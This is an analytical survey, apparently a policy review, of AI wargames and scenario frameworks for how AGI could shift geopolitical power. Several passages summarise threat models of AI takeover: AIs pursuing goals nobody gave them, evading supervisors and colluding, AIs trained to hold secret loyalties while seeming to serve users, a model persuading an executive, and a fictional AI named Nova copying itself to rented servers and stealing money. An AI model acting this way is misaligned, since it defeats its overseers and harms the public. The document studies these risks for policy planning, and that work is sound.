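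Players in two sessions disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted citizens to help as they would in wartime civil defence, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would smash equipment the country would need for its recovery.

The four sessions had 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. All 11 players in one session were officials, while another session had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

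### A pandemic and an economic crisis

RAND has also published results from scenarios in which AI causes harm without giving any country a lead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials and experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. It causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

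They disagreed about whether AI merely made existing biological threats worse or changed them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

The most recent results come from 26 games about economic disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports that in nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put entire categories of workers out of a job too quickly for existing safety nets to cope. A government dealing with such job losses might have less attention and money for a contest abroad, even if its own companies had built the AGI.

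### Exercises in Europe and Canada

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that used RAND's format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 players, who acted as members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model built by a company that the players' own government had funded.

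The officials could pressure the company, but that meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what the company told them. They also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. In the second turn, another developer published an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Pressuring the first company then achieved little, because criminals could switch to the new model.

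This crisis was smaller than the arrival of AGI, but as in Two Moonshots, officials had to make important decisions about an AI system they could not evaluate themselves. This problem is probably real, since it appeared in four countries and in quite different scenarios, though RAND designed or helped design all the sessions.

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, considered more extreme possibilities at a one-day workshop in Ottawa. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Participants discussed five ways AI might develop by 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) summarises them.

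| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as today | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | Very fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | At least one superintelligence out of control | Human extinction |

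The Canadian report treats hyperpower as a threat, although it is the clearest case of a windfall for one power. This is easy to understand from Canada's position, because an American president might expect to own the only superintelligence, and Canada would then have to live beside the country that controlled it.

The workshop report's boldest recommendation is that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The report also recommends arms control between the leading AI powers, and checks to stop a chief executive, a political leader or a single country from taking control of AI. It suggests that governments consider rules for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that an attack on an AI project would be less likely to escalate suddenly. If the leading powers won't cooperate, the report recommends that other countries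 start building agreements that those powers can join later.

It is hard to know how far the 30 participants shared these views. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote the report for a CIGI programme that promotes international governance of AI, and participants received a background paper with the scenarios in advance. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final version may not reflect all their opinions. They also discussed the scenarios but did not have to act in them, so the workshop is better evidence of what worried them than of what they would do under pressure.

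### Games with an opponent

Other exercises include an active adversary. In May 2026 the US Army invited executives from 14 technology companies and members of Cyber Command to imagine a cyberwar in 2027. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in the scenario, an adversary's AI kept adapting its attacks to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, since commanders might accept more risk in war than in peacetime. Adjusting human involvement in this way could lead a government to give up control of its AI gradually, for sensible reasons.

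On 21 July members of two congressional committees played the US government in a simulated crisis over Taiwan, against an AI agent playing the Chinese government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank that ran the game, had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having at least three more tokens there than the other side. The Americans spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It later attacked logistics software that the Americans had left undefended.

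CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026) concludes that the game showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, but the game couldn't have shown this, because nobody knows what Beijing would have done. The rules also favoured concentrating tokens on a few targets. If each side had 30 tokens and the defenders put three on every target, an attacker who knew this could put six on each of five targets and win all five.

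Games that follow an AI race to its end are rarer. Intelligence Rising, which researchers first developed in 2018, lets players explore how AI might develop and aims to make them more aware of catastrophic risks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, whose experience covered four years and 43 games, or nearly 200 hours of play. Their impressions are useful, but they are not a count of how many games ended in war, agreement or loss of control.

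*AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Its follow-up, *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), also draws on tabletop exercises. In it, countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Because the exercises helped shape these scenarios, an exercise that ends the way *AI 2027* does is not independent support for its forecast.

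A player in two of the team's later games described opposite endings. In one, American leaders were unusually competent and worried about AI. They negotiated a long pause, and humans won easily. In the other, China's leaders had those qualities, everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily. The person playing the AI drew its goals from a set that included loyal and disloyal ones, so the designers' choice of goals also affected how often humans could keep control.

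### What the games can and cannot establish

No published results give a meaningful rate of war, agreement or loss of control. RAND's sessions cannot end in war because they stop after two rounds of discussion, with a recommendation to the president. AI escaped control in all four Robot Insurgency sessions because the script required it.

Counting how the games ended would not help much in estimating the risk of war. If a game that could end in war never did so in six sessions, its true rate of war could still be as high as 39 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 43 peaceful sessions, that limit would fall to about 7 percent, but only for one set of rules and one kind of player. The world will have a single AGI crisis of a given kind, and the leaders involved may not resemble the volunteers.

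The volunteers are mostly Western, and many study AI for a living. They also have little at stake in a two-hour game, while a president who makes a risky move against China might be endangering his own cities. That could make players bolder than real leaders, or more willing to make concessions that voters would punish.

Games are more useful for finding things nobody has thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that no one can list the things that would never occur to him. A group of officials is more likely to notice, for example, that they have no trustworthy way to call Beijing when an AI may be listening. One group is enough to discover a missing procedure, and governments can often check whether it is in fact missing.

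Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also been privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it did not treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable. In October the G7 finance ministers said they would hold exercises on AI risks to the financial system but set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

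Repeating a game with one change could also produce better evidence about decisions. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again and giving players a tool to identify the attacker quickly. If groups with the tool stopped considering a confrontation with China, while similar groups without it still did, that would be a good reason to build it.

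## How analysts sort the possible futures

A crisis game follows one scenario for a couple of hours. Several research groups have instead tried to map the whole range of scenarios, so that a government can work out which one it is in and how to respond.

### RAND's eight scenarios

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight worlds that AGI might produce. They drafted some scenarios from the existing literature, then tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, writers on geopolitics and former policymakers. The drafts focused mostly on whether governments would manage to control AGI, but the experts kept returning to how many countries and companies would be able to build it. That question became one of the two axes in the final version, and the other is who gains power.

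The report draws on assumption-based planning, a method RAND published in 1993. A planner lists what must be true for a plan to work, then picks "signposts", events that would show that an assumption is failing. For example, a plan to keep AGI from China by withholding chips assumes that China cannot make good enough chips itself. A signpost would be a Chinese factory starting to make them.

Pavel and colleagues chose their eight scenarios for the size of the effects rather than for likelihood, so the scenarios aren't necessarily equally probable.

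| Scenario | Developers | Who gains | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Many | United States | Defence keeps pace with attack. America and its allies adopt AGI fast and restrict their rivals' chips. |
| Cold War 2 | Many | America's adversaries | AGI stays expensive, so China and the United States dominate. They reach rough parity. |
| The Wild Frontier | Many | Neither | AGI turns out to be cheap, or people steal or publish the models. Criminals and small groups get it too. |
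| The Corked Bottle | Many | Nobody, as development halts | An accident frightens governments into a treaty, though both superpowers cheat. |
| The New '90s | One | United States | AI favours attack, so Washington takes control of its development. Rivals fall over a year behind. |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One | China | Surveillance and central control help China absorb AGI, while job losses and disinformation weaken democracies. |
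| The AGI Coup | One | Neither | Companies in a hurry build AIs that escape control and work together. |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | Nobody, as development halts | China fears permanent decline and turns to force, perhaps over Taiwan. |

The New '90s is the clearest case of a windfall for one power. In that scenario, other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. China's actual lag has averaged seven months, so the United States would have to lengthen its lead, perhaps with stricter chip controls and better security at its laboratories.

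Stricter chip controls could also bring on Mushroom Cloud Computing, where China acts partly because American restrictions are severely damaging its economy. Pavel and colleagues compare its position with Japan's in 1941, when American sanctions helped persuade the Japanese government that war was better than decline. They note that China, unlike Japan, has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on world trade, which might make it more cautious. But its leaders might take the risk anyway if they thought AGI would settle the balance of power permanently. Stricter controls could therefore raise the chances of both the best and the worst outcome for Washington, and the RAND team gives no probabilities for weighing them.

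The table also reflects an American point of view. Cold War 2 counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its initial advantage, even though the two superpowers end up about equally strong. Pavel and colleagues also considered an outcome in which both superpowers gain at everyone else's expense. This may be the outcome that matters most to most of the world's countries, but they merged it into the others.

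### How a few people could seize power

In The AGI Coup, the AIs themselves take over. The scenario needs four things to be true:

- Capable AIs come to pursue goals that nobody gave them.
- Human supervisors fail to stop them, partly because people tend to defer to a machine when they are rushed or cannot check its answer.
- The AIs cooperate with one another.
- Together they are strong enough to push governments aside.

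Pavel and colleagues cite early research suggesting that language models can collude in secret, and say their scenario assumes collusion on a much larger scale than anyone has shown. They don't try to explain how the takeover would happen. They also put the scenario in the one-developer row, although several companies are racing in it.

A small group of people could take a similar route with AIs that obeyed them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them could refuse. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

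Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove that check. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AIs that answer only to him. A company executive could train AIs to secretly work for him while seeming to serve their users, and those AIs could pass this loyalty on to the successors they helped design. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade while nobody else had anything comparable. They would not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

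A sudden breakthrough would do most to open the third route. During an intelligence explosion, a company's internal model might be years ahead of anything its government had seen. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes one called Take-off, in which the American president grows worried about the power building up inside FrontierAI, the leading company. He asks its chief executive to release the internal model. The chief executive refuses at first, but the model persuades him to agree.

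Forethought's remedies include training AIs to refuse to help with a coup, letting outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the strongest systems. These fit badly with The New '90s, where Washington directs AI development and guards it closely. Restricting access makes the technology harder for China to steal but easier for an insider to misuse, so an American victory in the race might leave most Americans with less power than before.

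Such a regime could also be hard to remove. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that automated armies and bureaucracies could make authoritarian rule more durable than it has ever been. Dictators often fall when their own forces desert them, which automated forces might never do.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government before going to law school. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in January, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) start from what Washington does not know. They ask three questions:

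1. Will AI keep accelerating towards superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress stalls for a while and leaves AI brilliant at some tasks and poor at others?
2. Will a breakthrough be easy or hard for rivals to copy?
3. Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to copy American advances and put them to use?

Two answers to each question make eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Copying | Is China racing? | Advice for Washington |
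|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project and the strictest chip controls it can enforce. |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Protect the lead, slow down for safety and share access with allies. |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Keep racing, and build defences against each new danger. |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, or to block others. |
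| Five | Bounded | Hard | Yes | Fund long-term research and get AI into wide use. |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains. |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps by giving safe versions away. |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default. |

The advice for World One and World Seven differs most. In World One, whoever gets superintelligence first might keep its advantage indefinitely. The government might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, and impose the secrecy of a weapons programme. In World Seven, rivals soon copy every advance, so secrecy gains little. Sullivan and Feldman would consider publishing safe versions of important systems there to keep other countries from depending on Chinese ones. Chip controls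 might backfire. A government that mistook World Seven for World One would waste a fortune on a secret project while Chinese models spread around the world. The opposite mistake would be worse, because the government might publish the technology that decided the contest.

In World One, if the United States reached AGI first, it would also have to decide whether to stop everyone else from reaching it. Sullivan and Feldman leave that decision open. They think a mutual agreement to hold back is possible but fragile, since each side would gain so much by breaking it.

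The answer to their third question may not hold for long. They expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing "overnight". World Two could therefore turn into World One at a very bad time.

Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to think in probabilities but offer none of their own. The odds of each world depend on whether the factors that define it are linked. If an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 40 percent, the chance that copying is hard at 30 percent and the chance that China is racing at 50 percent, and the three are independent, World One has a 6 percent chance. If China is sure to race once superintelligence comes within reach, World One's chance doubles to 12 percent and World Two's falls to zero.

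They want the government to pick the most likely world as its base case, then test each policy against the others. A policy that works in most worlds, or that the government could reverse, is safer than one that would do great damage if the base case were wrong. More electricity, more research and closer ties with allies pass this test fairly easily, but a crash programme to build superintelligence fails it.

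The evidence so far suggests that copying is easy, since China has stayed within months of the United States. It is harder to give a yes-or-no answer on whether China is racing. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are racing towards other kinds of progress, because of shortages as well as government policy. Sullivan and Feldman accept that Chinese institutions may act at odds with one another, but think their combined behaviour will still be close to either racing or not racing.

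### Stokes's mechanisms and phases

Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, assumes that AGI is near or already here and asks how it would turn into power. He proposes five mechanisms:

- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- the political effects that follow

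A country with AGI could gain from any of the first three, but loss of control would hurt it and probably everyone else. Political effects might help or hurt the country, depending on whether the public saw AGI as a source of wealth or as the cause of unemployment.

Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. It would have to do specific, valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not. An AGI that could run an army's supply lines would be of little use if the computing cost more than the officers it replaced.

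He also divides the contest into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is on the cusp of it, in the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. A state whose rival is on the cusp must decide whether to interfere, while a state that alone has AGI must decide what to do before its rival catches up.

Stokes warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. Washington might then think both countries were still pursuing AGI while Beijing thought the Americans were about to reach it. An ordinary American decision, such as moving a company's researchers to a guarded site, could look to Beijing like the last step before a bid for dominance.

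### One breakthrough in three frameworks

Suppose that in spring 2027 an American company finds that its unreleased model can do all of the company's AI research without help, ten times as fast as before. The best Chinese company is seven months behind. The American company tells the White House within a week, and Beijing hears rumours within a month.

A breakthrough that puts one developer clearly ahead suggests the four one-actor scenarios in RAND's table. But a seven-month lead is too short for "The New '90s" unless the United States can slow China down. The result may be "The AGI Coup" if its owners can't control the model, or "Mushroom Cloud Computing" if the Chinese government panics. If China copies the model, the result is "Cold War 2", and if somebody publishes it, the result is "The Wild Frontier". At least five of the eight scenarios therefore remain possible after the breakthrough.

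Sullivan and Feldman's questions narrow the possibilities further. Automated research suggests superintelligence, the seven-month lag suggests that copying is easy, and the rumours would give China a strong reason to race. Those answers describe World Three, where the American government should keep going but put much of its effort into protecting computer networks, public health and infrastructure. But two of the answers could be wrong. The research might stall after a few months, as Ord's work on generation times allows, and the result would be World Seven. Or China might know how the model works but lack the chips to build one, and the result would be World One.

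Stokes would place the United States either on the cusp of AGI or already past it, depending on the definition. He would probably ask what else the model can do, because a model that only does AI research has not yet raised anyone's output, changed what people read or been used in combat. Of his five mechanisms, loss of control could begin soonest, because the model would already be designing its own successor.

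In all three frameworks, the outcome depends on what China does next, and all three suggest, to different degrees, that being ahead is not enough. Pavel and colleagues admit that a close follower might get most of the benefit, and Stokes thinks the value of a lead depends on what the leading country can do with it. Sullivan and Feldman are more willing to believe that a narrow lead could be decisive, provided the technology is hard to copy.

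The analysts disagree more about loss of control. The RAND report has a separate scenario for it, and it is one of Stokes's mechanisms, but it isn't one of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions. They treat it as a risk to manage, and suggest adding an axis for beneficial or dangerous superintelligence once superintelligence is clearly within reach. That would be rather late in this example, because the White House would need to know in the first week whether it could trust the model. The answer would affect whether to speed up, slow down or call Beijing.

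### What a plateau would change

The Centre for Future Generations asks whether AI progress will be fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several will control it. Its five scenarios have two endings each.

| Scenario | Premise | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and becomes cheap and common. | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate with capable but imperfect agents. | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
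| Diplomacy | A frightening accident leads governments to cooperate. | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms race | The United States and China run secret state projects. | Hot war; Multipolar world |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development. | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data and investors lose interest. By early 2027 defence analysts on both sides have decided that AI won't give anyone a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race has largely faded. With no breakthrough to fear, neither government has much reason to sabotage the other's data centres. FrontierAI then stakes everything on one last training run, with five times the computing power used to train any public model.

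In the scenario "A bright winter", the run falls short of expectations. Share prices fall, but people keep using the products they find useful, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later, another company publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good, with safeguards against retraining it for harmful purposes. A research group breaks the safeguards by December 2027, and criminals use the unrestricted versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. Relations between the major powers worsen, partly because each tends to ignore hackers who attack its rivals. Washington, Brussels and Beijing eventually ban the publication of large models, but nobody can recall the ones already online.

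Decentralised mayhem is, strictly speaking, about a plateau that ends, but it shows how the world could become much less stable without any country gaining a decisive lead. The jump in ability is modest, and a competitor matches it within months.

The plateau in the story was due by late 2026 but did not happen. The story's models still fumble basic reasoning, whereas a real model, Claude, helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Progress could still level off from a much higher starting point, which is roughly what Sullivan and Feldman mean by bounded and jagged AI. A late plateau would give rivals time to catch up and make it hard for one country to stay ahead. But it would also leave AI that is very good at hacking, and followers would have years to copy it, so "Decentralised mayhem" may now be a better guide to a plateau than "A bright winter".

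Slow progress does not necessarily spread power evenly, either. In Silicon blackmail, one of the endings of the Centre for Future Generations' Big AI, five American companies control the agents that European businesses rely on. When Brussels refuses to weaken its rules, the companies begin to suspend their services, and the European economy suffers. The companies can exert this pressure without superintelligence or an army because their customers have no alternative.

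### Who counts as an actor

The American government neither owns the leading laboratories nor decides what they build, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge, yet most of these frameworks treat the United States as a single decision-maker. Some of those companies would like to put large data centres abroad, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser, which might benefit their shareholders more than the Pentagon. In Silicon blackmail, the companies gain most of the power, and Washington might not be able to make them use it for any national purpose.

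Governments elsewhere might sort the possible futures along different axes. The Canadian report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota lists six dangers, including national decline if a country adopts AI too slowly and people losing their say in decisions if it adopts AI too eagerly. Smaller countries have to avoid both, whoever wins the AGI race.

The Chinese reaction to the CNAS report was sharper. The report recommended an exercise on stopping China from developing AGI, which an American official could regard as routine planning. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) called the report "reckless in the extreme" in its headline. It wrote that an American think tank was using a technology that did not yet exist as a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure, and was pushing a technological contest towards a shooting war. When a framework is written to help one government prepare, the other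 can take it as evidence of what that government intends.

### Reading the signs

Each framework would be more useful if a government could tell which future was coming. The RAND method calls for signposts, but Pavel and colleagues give only the assumptions behind each scenario and leave readers to work out the signposts. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly others reproduce new abilities, and changes in Chinese investment. CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds.

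The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported on a discussion in which experts called benchmark scores a poor guide to strategic risk. The experts would instead look for systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes.

| Sign | When an outsider could read it |
|---|---|
| Chips, power supplies and data centres | Months or years ahead, but they show who could build AGI, not who has |
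| How much AI research AI does | Early, but only if the company tells someone |
| How fast rivals copy a new ability | Only after a rival has copied it |
| Whether China is racing | Unclear until late, since a shortage of chips can look like restraint |
| A serious accident | Possibly in time, but only by luck |

The speed of copying is the most important factor in Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, and among the slowest to measure. Suppose a rival has a one-in-seven chance of copying a breakthrough in any given month if copying is easy, and a one-in-24 chance if it is hard. An analyst who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be only 66 percent confident that copying is hard after six months without a copy, and 79 percent confident after a year. If the breakthrough started an intelligence explosion, the outcome might be settled long before she was sure whether copying was hard.

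A widening gap is just as ambiguous. RAND researchers use the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself because better AI earns more money, which its owner spends on improving the AI further. They argue that once this process takes hold, followers can no longer catch up through competition or new policies. But a temporary lead can look the same at first. In the earlier example of a country six months ahead, the gap grew tenfold in half a year and would have seemed permanent to anyone who stopped watching then, but it vanished in the next six months.

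Companies can also hide the most important sign. In Take-off, FrontierAI releases a model at the end of 2027 and announces that it has reached AGI. Outsiders argue about whether the claim is true, and few know that the model is already five months out of date. If the company's research was moving ten times as fast as usual, those five months would equal more than four years of ordinary progress.

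Secrecy can itself be a sign of a major weapons or AI project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. In the Arms race scenario, satellites photograph new construction in Hubei, and well-known Chinese researchers go quiet on social media. But companies also go quiet for harmless reasons. A suspicious government could easily have taken Anthropic's pause in public releases in November 2026 for the start of a secret project.

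An accident would be easier to see. In the Diplomacy scenario, an AI called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before FrontierAI and the American military shut it down. The damage is small, but the shock brings governments to a summit and leads to the first real limits on AI. The Corked Bottle also depends on a scare that comes early enough. Real governments may need a bigger scare, since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 did not lead them to limit how fast companies could develop AI.

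*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, and that rivals may therefore attack early. It proposes a shared international AI programme to prevent this. Stokes has suggested a more immediate step, telling an online audience that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify espionage or strikes against Chinese data centres. Setting that standard in advance might keep a president from acting on a rumour, so long as it was high enough and officials did not lower it in a crisis.

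Officials who doubt they could read any of these signs in time could follow Frelinger and Mueller and prepare for disaster whatever course AGI takes. Hospitals and power stations that could survive a serious cyberattack would be useful in World Three, Cold War 2 and Decentralised mayhem, so a government could start work on them without knowing which future was coming.
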